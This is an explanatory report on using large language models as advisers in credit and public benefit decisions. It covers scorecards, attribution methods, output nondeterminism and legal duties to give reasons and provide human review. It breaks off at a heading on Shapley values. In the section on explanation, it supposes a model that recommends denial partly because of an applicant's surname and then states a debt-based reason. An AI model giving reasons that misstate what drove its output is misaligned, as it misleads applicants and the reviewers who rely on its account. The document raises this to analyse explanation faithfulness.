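# Explaining and overseeing large language models in credit and public benefit decisions

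## How language models enter credit and benefit decisions

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one fragment at a time, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Lenders and public benefit agencies have begun to use these models on case files, which contain the forms, pay stubs, statements and letters used to decide whether someone gets a mortgage, food assistance or unemployment pay. The models are usually limited to advisory use, in which the model makes a recommendation or writes a draft and a human reviewer has the authority to make the decision. The reviewer may be a loan officer, a caseworker or a referee who hears appeals. United States law requires institutions to give reasons for many of these decisions, so it matters whether anyone can find out how the model produced its output.

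### How institutions decide loans and benefit claims

To judge whether an applicant will repay, a lender collects proof of identity, income and existing debts, obtains a credit report, and usually runs a predictive model, such as a scorecard, that computes a score from fixed fields. Lenders differ in how much human judgment they add to the score. In *FinTech and Traditional Banks*, Cometa describes traditional banks as relying on expert judgment, with credit committees overseeing decisions that take days or weeks. Fintech lenders use highly automated models to answer in minutes, and often involve people only in escalated cases.

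An applicant who is wrongly denied a loan may be unable to buy a house or pay for a course of study, and the lender loses the interest. When a lender wrongly approves a loan, it can lose the unpaid principal, and the borrower can end up with a default on record. Lenders clearly see only the wrong approvals, because they learn which of their loans went bad but not whether an applicant they turned away would have repaid.

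A benefit decision depends more on entitlement than on prediction. In the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food assistance program, a state caseworker establishes who lives in the household and what they earn. The rules then determine whether the household qualifies and how much it receives. A claimant who disagrees can appeal to an official who hears evidence and writes a ruling.

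Payment errors are common in SNAP. Ballotpedia's *USDA releases SNAP error rate data* defines them as benefits that went to an ineligible household, were paid in the wrong amount or were based on misapplied rules. States check about 50,000 case files a year for such errors, and federal staff re-examine roughly half of them, according to the Fox 5 NY news report *USDA*. The US Department of Agriculture, which runs the program, reported in June 2026 that the national error rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments combined (USDA, 2026). States have to make up underpayments and recover overpayments, so a family can owe money because of a caseworker's mistake. States with error rates of 6% or more will also have to cover 5%, 10% or 15% of benefit costs, in most cases as soon as October 2027. The error rate covers only benefits that states paid out,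 so it leaves out households that caseworkers wrongly turned away.

### How a scorecard reaches a score

The classic scorecard is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted fields to estimate the probability p that a borrower will default:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

Each x is a field from the application, each β is a weight that the lender estimated from past loans, and β₀ is a constant. An invented applicant earns $4,000 a month in wages and pays $1,800 a month on existing debts, so her debt-to-income ratio is 45%. She has missed one payment in the past two years and has held her job for three years. With invented weights, her score is as follows.

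| Field | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −3.0 |
| Debt-to-income ratio (%) | 45 | 0.04 | +1.8 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Years in job | 3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Sum | | | −1.0 |

A sum of −1.0 corresponds to a default probability of about 27%. If the lender's cutoff is 20%, it denies the loan.

The last column is an attribution, a number or ranking that measures how much each input contributed to one output. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attribution for a logistic regression is complete and exact, because the contributions and the constant add up to the prediction. The attribution still depends on which applicant is used for comparison. The debt ratio contributes 1.8 compared with an applicant who has no debts, but only 0.6 compared with a typical applicant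 whose ratio is 30%, which is only slightly more than the missed payment contributes.

Many lenders have moved to ensembles of decision trees, which capture interactions between fields and have no single weight per field. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) found in *AI's impact on banking* that such models were the main type of AI for credit scoring among 13 European banks. Lenders often explain these models with SHAP, a method from cooperative game theory that splits the difference between an applicant's output and a baseline into a signed share for each field. The baseline and the shares add up to the output, much as a scorecard's constant and contributions do. A tree ensemble is harder to inspect than a scorecard, but each uses the same named fields for every applicant.

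### How a language model reaches a recommendation

A language model takes text as input, so if part of the file is a table, someone first has to turn its fields into text, a step known as serialization. *Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to do this. One format lists labels and values ("age: 32, sex: female"), another uses short clauses ("age is 32, sex is female"), and a third uses ordinary prose ("A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan"). Although the facts were the same, the choice of format changed both the accuracy of the models' loan predictions and the gap between their treatment of men and women.

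The same experiment compared ten open models, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and FinMA families, with a plain logistic regression on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States. None of the ten beat the regression when the prompt used the label-and-value format and included no worked examples. That comparison favored the regression because it had trained on 80% of each dataset, and adding a few examples to the prompt improved the language models' results. All ten models are more than two years old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems. A more basic difference is that a language model's results can change with the wording of its prompt, whereas a scorecard doesn't use a prompt.

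The prompt, which is the full text the model receives, contains the serialized fields, any letters or statements, and instructions such as "assess this application under the attached policy." Many systems also search stored documents for passages that resemble the case, such as a page of the lending manual or part of a hearing transcript, and add these to the prompt. Software then splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The system selects one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation until the text is complete.

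Suppose the text has reached the word "Recommendation," and the model assigns 70% to "deny" and 30% to "approve." The 70% measures how well "deny" continues the text, not the applicant's chance of default. *Large Language Models for Credit Risk*, a 2026 textbook chapter, explains that a lender would have to calibrate such numbers against actual defaults before using them as estimates of risk.

Many models generate a passage of reasoning before making a recommendation. They use the earlier sentences as input for each new one, so an early error, such as treating verified income as unverified, can affect the recommendation.

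Choosing a token from the probabilities is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, when the system always takes the most probable token, the same prompt often produces different outputs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI lab Thinking Machines, traces the cause to the way servers process many users' requests in batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, and a different order gives a slightly different sum. Occasionally the difference is enough to make another token the most probable, and the text diverges from there. The lab also showed how to remove the effect, though doing so makes the system slower.

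Measured rates at which models give different outputs for the same input vary widely. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that the small commercial model gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature zero, and the open model llama3.1-8b less than a tenth of the time. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) tested another small model, Qwen2.5:7B, on financial tasks and found it fully consistent at temperature zero. At a temperature of 0.2, its consistency fell to 56% on questions it answered from retrieved documents, while its summaries and database queries stayed identical. These figures do not measure how often decisions change, since two differently worded memos may recommend the same thing. But because outputs can vary, an institution cannot count on rerunning a case to find out what the reviewer saw.

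A language model differs most from the scorecard above in its internal workings. The scorecard gives the debt ratio a weight of 0.04 in every file, and anyone with the formula can read that weight. A language model has billions of weights, and none of them stands for "income." The word and the figure enter as tokens, and the weights that process them also process the applicant's job title, the policy manual and everything else in the prompt. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) describes how such models spread a feature over many neurons, the small computing units that make up the network, while a single neuron can encode two opposing concepts. An investigator therefore cannot read each factor's contribution directly from the weights and has to estimate it, by experiment or by analyzing the model's internal activity.

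### The jobs a model can take on

Banks accept this opacity because much of what they need to know is in documents. *Large Language Models for Credit Risk* estimates that roughly two-thirds of the information an experienced underwriter uses is unstructured. Chad Koziel, an assistant vice president at TD Bank Group, said in American Banker's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (2026) that people used to work out applicants' income because fixed rules cannot reliably do so when pay stubs vary, rental income is added, or documents are blurry phone photos.

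Language models can do quite different jobs in these decisions, as an invented benefit appeal helps show. A warehouse worker quit after his employer moved him to the night shift. The agency refused him unemployment benefits because he had left voluntarily, and he appealed.

| Job | Loan file | Benefit appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts | Finds monthly income in pay stubs and bank statements | Finds the date he left and the reason he gave |
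| Answering policy questions | Cites the lender's rule on counting rent as income | Cites the state's rule on good cause for quitting |
| Summarizing | Condenses the documents to a page | Condenses the hearing transcript |
| Drafting | Writes the credit memo or the denial letter | Writes proposed findings and a ruling |
| Recommending | Proposes denial | Proposes upholding the refusal |
| Deciding | Denies the loan with no person's approval | Issues the ruling with no person's approval |

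One product often does several of these tasks. TD's system classifies documents, extracts information, calculates income, checks figures against policy, searches for discrepancies and writes the underwriter's memo, according to Banking Exchange's *TD Launches Agentic AI to Improve Real Estate Secured Lending*.

Recent accounts place most bank use in the upper rows of the table. Machado (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, said in the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not* that more than 85% of the large banks under European supervision use some form of AI, but that they use generative AI mainly in IT operations, legal and document analysis, and customer support. None of the 13 banks in the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reported using generative AI for credit scoring; they cited development time, cost and trustworthiness. Accounting advisers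 told Lugo (2026), in *Banks are using AI to review loans*, that banks use AI to update credit scores and collateral values and to match terms across loan documents, while people still decide how much to reserve against bad loans. By October, the division between AI and human work had become less clear, at least in business lending. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reported that banks were letting AI tools of unspecified type score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules.

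### Where advice begins to shape the result

The tasks listed above "recommending" can determine a decision even though they look clerical. Suppose the loan applicant also rents out part of her house for $2,000 a month, and the evidence is a lease on page 60 of her file and a run of deposits in her bank statements. If the language model misses the rent, her debt ratio is 45%, the scorecard gives a 27% chance of default, and the lender denies the loan. If the model counts the rent, her monthly income is $6,000, the ratio falls to 30%, and the estimate drops to about 17%, which is under the cutoff. The model's extraction settles the outcome here, even though the model recommends nothing, an ordinary scorecard does the scoring, and a loan officer signs the decision.

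In the appeal, the same thing can happen through emphasis. The worker testified that he had asked twice to return to days because he had no childcare at night. In its letter, the employer states only that he resigned. A summary could open with the resignation and leave out his requests without stating anything false. But in many states the case may depend on whether he tried to keep the job, and a referee who works from the summary will not see the evidence that he did.

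How much a model's advice influences a decision depends on what the reviewer still looks at. A loan officer who opens the bank statements can catch rent that the model left out, though checking uses some of the time the model saved. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told American Banker that verification can take longer than expected and that people get bored and check carelessly. The European Central Bank noted that at some banks the "human in the loop" only explained the decision to customers who asked.

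Overreliance means following a wrong recommendation, as when a loan officer signs the denial without noticing the lease. Underreliance means rejecting a correct one, as when an officer who distrusts the software strikes out rent that the model counted correctly. An override is a decision that departs from the model's recommendation. It can correct an error or introduce one, so people can learn little from the number of overrides unless they know which decisions were right.

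### Four meanings of explanation

Banks and their supervisors agree that AI should be explainable, but the ECB found in its workshops that banks had no common understanding of what that means in practice. This is partly because people in different roles need different things from an explanation. Machado lists decision-makers, who must understand what drives an output; risk managers, who challenge it; auditors, who review it independently; and senior managers, who answer for its use.

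A general account of the system covers what the model is for, what goes into it, how the bank tested it and where it tends to fail. Senior managers need this account to approve a system, but it cannot explain why a particular applicant was refused.

To explain an individual decision, someone must establish which inputs drove the output. A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the output, whether or not it sounds plausible. A scorecard's table of contributions is faithful by construction. A language model can write a self-explanation, a set of reasons for its own recommendation, but fluent writing does not show that the explanation is faithful. If a model recommended denial partly because of the applicant's surname and then wrote that her debts were too high, a loan officer might find that reason sensible. Geng and colleagues distinguish two uses that can produce similar text: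 a language model can put into words an attribution that another method has calculated, or it can rank the factors itself.

The reasons given to an applicant are meant to help her correct an error, contest the decision or improve her chances next time. In US lending, they usually arrive in an adverse action notice, which a creditor must send when it denies credit or offers worse terms. The notice must give specific reasons or state the applicant's right to obtain them. In a benefit appeal, the reasons are part of the ruling. Attributions may inform these reasons, but a list of each input's contribution still has to be turned into a reason the applicant can use.

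An auditor needs a record to reconstruct the case later. One of Lugo's interviewees said that for loan-loss estimates, regulators and auditors want to know which factors the AI used, how they led to the figure and why the outcome differs between loans, all in a form they can verify. For a language model, such a record would have to include the model version, the prompt, the retrieved passages, the output and any changes the reviewer made. In the case of the missing rent, the notice might read "debts too high in relation to income," which would accurately report the scorecard's result, but only the record of the extraction step would show that the income figure was wrong.

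## What the law requires decision-makers to explain and review

United States credit law regulates the reasons a lender gives for a decision but lets the lender choose who or what makes it. Benefit law and European data protection law also regulate the decision-maker. Under these laws, it therefore matters when a recommendation that someone routinely accepts becomes the decision itself, a question that mostly doesn't arise under US credit law.

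### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, entitles people who are refused credit to a statement of reasons. Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the act, a creditor generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them.

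The creditor has this duty however it reached the decision. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, a creditor has denied an application once it evaluates a person's information, decides not to approve the request and tells her so. A lender's chatbot that tells someone she would not get a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy may therefore trigger the duty, even if she never filled in a form.

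Congress wanted applicants to be able to use the reasons creditors give them. The 1976 Senate report, quoted in a court opinion on law.co, cites a recent change of employment as an example of a helpful reason. It adds that the statement of reasons gives applicants a chance to correct a mistake when a creditor relied on "misinformation or inadequate information."

A creditor must give specific reasons for a refusal, including the principal ones. It cannot simply cite its internal policies or tell the applicant that her score was too low. The CFPB's official interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. It also requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the creditor actually considered or scored. The creditor does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is a sufficient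 reason.

So the lender can tell the applicant whose rental income was overlooked that she has "excessive obligations in relation to income," a phrase from the regulation's sample form, without telling her what income figure it used. She would have to guess that the lender had missed the lease.

For scorecards, the official interpretation accepts several ways of picking the principal reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among all applicants, or with the average among those who only just passed. Suppose nobody in either group missed a payment. If the average debt ratio among all applicants is 30%, this applicant's debts count slightly more than her missed payment, as before. If the average among those who only just passed is 40%, her ratio adds only 0.2, and the missed payment becomes the main reason. Her notice could list both factors, but in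 a system with hundreds of inputs, the choice of comparison group can determine which factors appear.

Regulation B reserves the term "credit scoring system" for methods that a creditor derives from data on past applicants and validates statistically. It calls every other method a judgmental system, and a general-purpose language model that reads an applicant's file would usually be one. In a judgmental system, a creditor may use an applicant's age only to assess a relevant element of creditworthiness, such as how long their income will last. A prompt that begins "age: 32," like those Azime and colleagues tested, is therefore a legal risk.

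Under the official interpretation, the reasons from a judgmental system must relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision." That wording implies a human underwriter. If a loan officer reads the bank statements and reaches her own view, her reasons are the lender's reasons, and the notice can be accurate even if nobody knows how the model reached its recommendation. If she simply adopts the model's recommendation, the factors behind the refusal are the model's. The lender then needs a faithful explanation of the recommendation, and whether attribution can provide one is a technical question.

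Many cases will fall in between because an officer reads the model's summary and agrees with it. The closest guidance is the interpretation's rule for lenders that combine a scorecard with human judgment. These lenders must give reasons from the stage at which the applicant failed, or from both stages if the score was inconclusive and a person then refused the loan. By analogy, a notice based only on the officer's reasoning would be incomplete if the model's recommendation also led to the refusal.

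Regulation B also requires creditors to keep the recorded information they used to evaluate a consumer's application until 25 months after they notify the applicant. A memo that a model wrote for the loan officer appears to qualify, so the lender should keep the original and not count on regenerating it.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a further notice when a lender bases a refusal even partly on a credit report. *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI* (Dankworth, Gesser and colleagues, 2023) explains that the FCRA and ECOA requirements partly overlap. The FCRA notice mainly concerns the source of the information. The lender must identify the credit bureau, disclose any credit score it used and list the key factors that lowered that score. According to the text on regalert.today, the lender must also tell the applicant that the bureau did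 not make the decision and cannot explain it. The applicant can then get a free copy of her report and dispute any errors.

If a language model reads a credit report along with the rest of the file, the lender can hardly rule out that the report influenced a recommendation to refuse, so it will usually owe the FCRA notice as well. But the notice would not help the applicant with the missing rent, because the lender misread its own file and her credit report may be accurate.

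### The withdrawn circulars on AI

The CFPB previously applied these rules to AI explicitly. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it concluded that creditors who base credit decisions on complex algorithms may not use a model so opaque that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. In Circular 2023-03 (2023), it concluded that creditors using AI may not rely on the checklist in the sample forms when none of the listed reasons accurately describes the real one. For instance, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

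The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duties that the circulars interpreted are still in the statute and the regulation, which limits the effect of the withdrawal. Under the appendix to Regulation B, which CustomsMobile reproduces as of August 2026, proper use of the sample forms still satisfies the requirement to give reasons. However, a creditor does not comply by checking the closest reason on the list if that was not the factor it used, which is essentially the conclusion of Circular 2023-03.

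*CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), from the law firm Venable, advises clients that other regulators, plaintiffs and courts may have adopted positions from the withdrawn documents. Applicants can also sue under ECOA themselves and recover up to $10,000 in punitive damages in an individual case. The withdrawal removed the clear federal statement that a model's complexity is no excuse, but the regulation contains no exception for complexity.

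A more substantial change to Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three parts, none of which concerns notices. One removes the "effects test," under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group more than others, even without intent to discriminate. Without that test, a challenge under Regulation B depends more on why the lender refused a particular person, and the lender's stated reasons are often the applicant's first evidence.

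Federal law does not require the notice to mention that the lender used AI. In August 2026 the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) urged members of the House Financial Services Committee to consider requiring that disclosure, along with specific reasons and a right to dispute the decision.

### Guidance from bank regulators

Bank regulators also supervise the models themselves through guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank will lose money or harm customers because a model is wrong or misused. On April 17, 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced guidance from 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving," and banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it.

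The guidance therefore covers a large bank's scorecard but not the language model that supplies the scorecard's income figure. In the missing-rent case, the mistake arose in the language model.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the exclusion in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026). She argued that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that fast-changing technology may need a different approach. In July, she made a broader case for leaving the choice of uses to banks in *Responsible innovation and financial inclusion* (Bowman, 2026). She argued that banks know their customers, communities and appetite for risk better than regulators do, and that prescriptive rules could block innovations that extend credit to more people. AI might help a lender assess someone who has little credit history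 but enough cash flow to repay. Bowman acknowledged that using AI in decisions about individual customers' credit poses greater legal compliance challenges than other uses.

Her argument is stronger for supervision than for the duty to give reasons. A bank can judge its own tolerance for loan losses because it bears them, but it has less incentive to look for wrongful refusals, which it does not otherwise see.

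On November 4, the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for examiners that covers credit decisions and focuses mainly on generative AI and agents. The framework uses "super intelligence," the federal government's new term for AI in general. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk and suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. Schroeder (2026) reported in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that such documents do not bind banks as rules do, though banks typically follow them closely.

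The OCC's framework distinguishes two kinds of human oversight, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). With a "human in the loop," someone reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. With a "human on the loop," someone monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Advisory use is a human-in-the-loop arrangement. As an example, the OCC says a simple program that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. This comparison is reasonable for a model that edits memos, but it would be a poor guide to the risk of one that calculates an applicant's income.

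Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized the framework later in November. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objected that the framework ignores the risk of models rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason and leaves banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the framework acknowledges that AI's opacity can make an outcome harder to explain and that a bank's legal obligations stay the same. But it describes compliance measures as things a bank "may consider," which supports the complaint that it leaves much to the bank.

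Better Markets also found the framework inconsistent about whether AI is a separate risk. Under the framework, banks need not define a separate risk appetite for AI, but their boards may establish one. These statements are compatible, but they leave a bank unsure what an examiner will expect. NJTODAY.NEWS reported that the group also wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. ECOA already gives applicants a right to reasons, so the audits would be the bigger change.

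### Notices, hearings and staff in benefit programs

A benefit claimant in the United States has procedural rights that a loan applicant lacks, because the government makes the decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that due process entitles welfare recipients to a hearing before the state cuts off their aid. The agency must give them timely notice that explains its reasons. At the hearing, they can present evidence, speak for themselves and question opposing witnesses. The decision-maker must be impartial and base the ruling only on the law and the evidence presented at the hearing. The decision-maker should also state the reasons for the ruling and the evidence that supports it.

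The Court limited *Goldberg* in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). It weighed the claimant's interest, the risk of error and the burden on the agency, and allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. *Goldberg* also concerned people who were already receiving aid, so applicants rely largely on the statutes for each program. The Social Security Act, for example, requires states to offer a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal to anyone whose unemployment claim they deny.

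In the case of the warehouse worker who quit after his employer moved him to nights, these rules do not stop the referee from using a model to draft the ruling, but they require the referee to decide on the evidence. A summary that omits the worker's requests to return to days cannot replace his testimony. If the referee relies on a document that the model retrieved but nobody introduced at the hearing, the worker has had no chance to answer it. To comply, the referee would need to check the draft's findings against the transcript and be able to identify the evidence for each one.

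Courts have applied these principles to automated benefit decisions, though in older cases about much simpler systems. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, people with developmental disabilities challenged a formula that Idaho used to set their Medicaid budgets. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order against the state because its notices did not adequately explain why the recipients' budgets had fallen. The formula was a predictive model with a fixed set of inputs, and a state that could not explain a language model's output would face at least as much difficulty.

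Federal regulations set many of the notice and appeal requirements for SNAP, the food assistance program. A denial notice must explain the basis for the denial and the household's right to a hearing. Before reducing or ending benefits, the state must usually give at least 10 days' notice and explain its reasons in easily understandable language. A household that appeals can examine its case file. The hearing official must not have been directly involved in the original decision. The ruling must summarize the facts, give reasons and identify the supporting evidence and regulations.

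SNAP law also restricts who may decide eligibility. The Food and Nutrition Act requires states to use staff hired under merit-system (civil-service) standards to certify households as eligible. A regulation, 7 CFR 272.4, bars volunteers and others who do not work for the state agency from conducting the eligibility interview or certifying applicants. A model can read pay stubs and propose a benefit amount, but an agency employee has to certify the household.

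These staffing rules predate language models, and they specify who employs the caseworker but set no standard for how closely she must examine the file. A caseworker who approves 200 recommendations in an afternoon may still satisfy them. The notice and hearing rules protect claimants more in practice, because the agency has to support its decision with evidence on appeal.

### When advice counts as a decision in the European Union

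European law deals more directly with a reviewer who approves an automated decision without examining it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An institution may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the institution relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

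Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A token human review does not take a decision outside the article, according to guidelines that European data protection regulators revised in 2018. For a review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, supplied a score for her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave only general information, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores. The Court of Justice held that producing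 the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract.

The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap. The lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the bureau could avoid explaining it because it had not refused the loan. *SCHUFA* concerned a predictive model at a separate company, so it does not settle every case in which a bank runs its own language model. Under the same test, though, a court could treat the model's recommendation as the decision if loan officers almost always refuse when it recommends refusal.

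The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly." A low override rate would be ambiguous evidence. A lender that wants to stay outside Article 22 would do better to show what its reviewers examined, how long they had and what they could change. Otherwise it can accept that the decision is automated, rely on one of the exceptions and provide the safeguards.

If a decision is automated in this sense, the GDPR also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved." The Court explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description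 of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that a company might explain how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

For a language model, that amounts to reporting the result of a counterfactual test, for instance that the model would have recommended approval if it had counted $2,000 of monthly rent. The ruling also prevents companies from citing trade secrets to refuse an explanation outright. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

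These rights create an odd incentive, because the applicant's claim under the GDPR to an explanation of the model weakens as human review becomes more genuine. Newer EU laws narrow this gap in protection. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Its rights apply whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if the decision is not solely automated. The consumer can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, express her view and request a review.

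### The AI Act's rules on oversight

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Under Article 26, the banks and agencies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

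Article 86 also gives a person the right to an explanation when an institution makes a significant decision about her "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output and she believes the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The institution must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers advisory use, since the output does not have to be the only basis for the decision.

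The Act exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for an assessment. A lender might argue that a model that sorts documents qualifies. The exemption never applies to profiling, which includes automated evaluation of a person's economic situation or reliability. Using a model to recommend refusing a loan would almost certainly count as profiling. It is less clear whether using one only to extract income figures would.

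Lenders do not yet have to meet most of these requirements. They were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in May EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk rules for these uses, including Articles 14 and 26, to December 2, 2027. The postponement did not expressly move Article 86, which is in a different chapter. But that article depends on the postponed rules that define a high-risk system, so an applicant would have difficulty using it before that date.

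### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

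The new law generally allows automated decisions, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. The institution must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A lender that provides these safeguards can therefore have a language model refuse loans in Britain. Unlike the test in *SCHUFA*, the statute's test focuses on what the reviewer contributed, though a reviewer who nearly always follows a score would struggle to meet either test.

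British benefit law is also more permissive than SNAP law. The Social Security Act 1998 expressly allows a computer to make many benefit decisions, as long as an official is responsible for operating it. Claimants can still challenge the result before a tribunal.

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British lenders, has so far applied its existing rules to AI. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and separate rules make named senior managers accountable for their areas of the business. In January 2026 the authority opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond, and how regulators may need to respond. The review does not itself create duties for lenders.

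### Reasons, a human decision-maker or both

Using a model only to advise a human decision-maker has different legal consequences depending on the law that applies. It does not relieve a US lender of any duty to give reasons. SNAP rules require some human involvement. Under the GDPR, genuine human review can take the decision outside Article 22.

| Rule | Reasons owed to the person | Human decision-maker |
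|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Specific, accurate principal reasons, at once or on request | Not required |
| FCRA | Source of the credit report, plus any score used and its key factors | Not required |
| *Goldberg* hearings | Reasons in the notice and the ruling, with the evidence relied on | Impartial decision-maker |
| SNAP | Basis for a denial or cut, and a reasoned ruling on appeal | Agency employee certifies; impartial official hears appeals |
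| GDPR | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | Required unless an exception applies; human intervention available under the contract and consent exceptions |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Clear explanation of an assessment that involves automated processing | Human intervention and review on request |
| AI Act, mostly from December 2027 | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | Competent human oversight |
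| Britain's 2025 act | Information about significant automated decisions | Human intervention on request |

Rules that require both stated reasons and a human decision-maker are the hardest to satisfy with a nominal review. A benefits referee who signs a model's draft must have weighed the evidence, and the ruling must give the reasons for the result. A referee who hasn't read the transcript breaches the first requirement even if the draft is well reasoned, and a referee who has read it carefully still breaches the second if the ruling gives the wrong reasons.

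## Tracing a recommendation to facts in the file

If a loan officer adopts a language model's recommendation to refuse a loan, the lender has to work out which facts in the file led to the recommendation. Attribution methods try to do this for one file at a time. Some edit the file, run the model again and compare the outputs. Others follow the calculation inside the model, which requires access that many lenders lack. Sound methods can disagree about which facts mattered, even when the file contains only three.

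### Leaving out one fact

Suppose a file contains a regular income (I), missed payments (M) and a gap in employment (G). An analyst runs the model on every combination of these facts and records the probability it assigns to "approve" as the next word. That probability is not the applicant's chance of repaying.

| Facts in the prompt | Probability of "approve" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| I | 0.70 |
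| M | 0.30 |
| G | 0.45 |
| I and M | 0.60 |
| I and G | 0.60 |
| M and G | 0.10 |
| I, M and G | 0.35 |

The simplest method, leave-one-out, compares the full file with the same file minus one fact. The full file gets 0.35. Removing either the missed payments or the employment gap raises the figure to 0.60, so each contributes −0.25. Removing the income lowers it to 0.10, so the income contributes +0.25.

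This takes only four runs, and an applicant could use the answer. If the lender approves loans at 0.50 or above, removing either the missed payments or the gap would have changed the result.

But the three contributions add up to −0.25, while the facts together lowered the probability by only 0.15, from 0.50 to 0.35. The mismatch comes from interactions, which are effects that facts have only in combination. On their own, the missed payments lower the probability by 0.20 and the gap lowers it by 0.05. Together they lower it by 0.40, which is 0.15 more than the sum of their separate effects. Leave-one-out counts that extra 0.15 twice, once in the contribution of the missed payments and once in that of the gap.

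Repeated information causes the opposite error. If a credit report and a bank statement both show the missed payments, deleting either document may leave the probability unchanged. Leave-one-out then gives each document a contribution of zero.

### Shapley values

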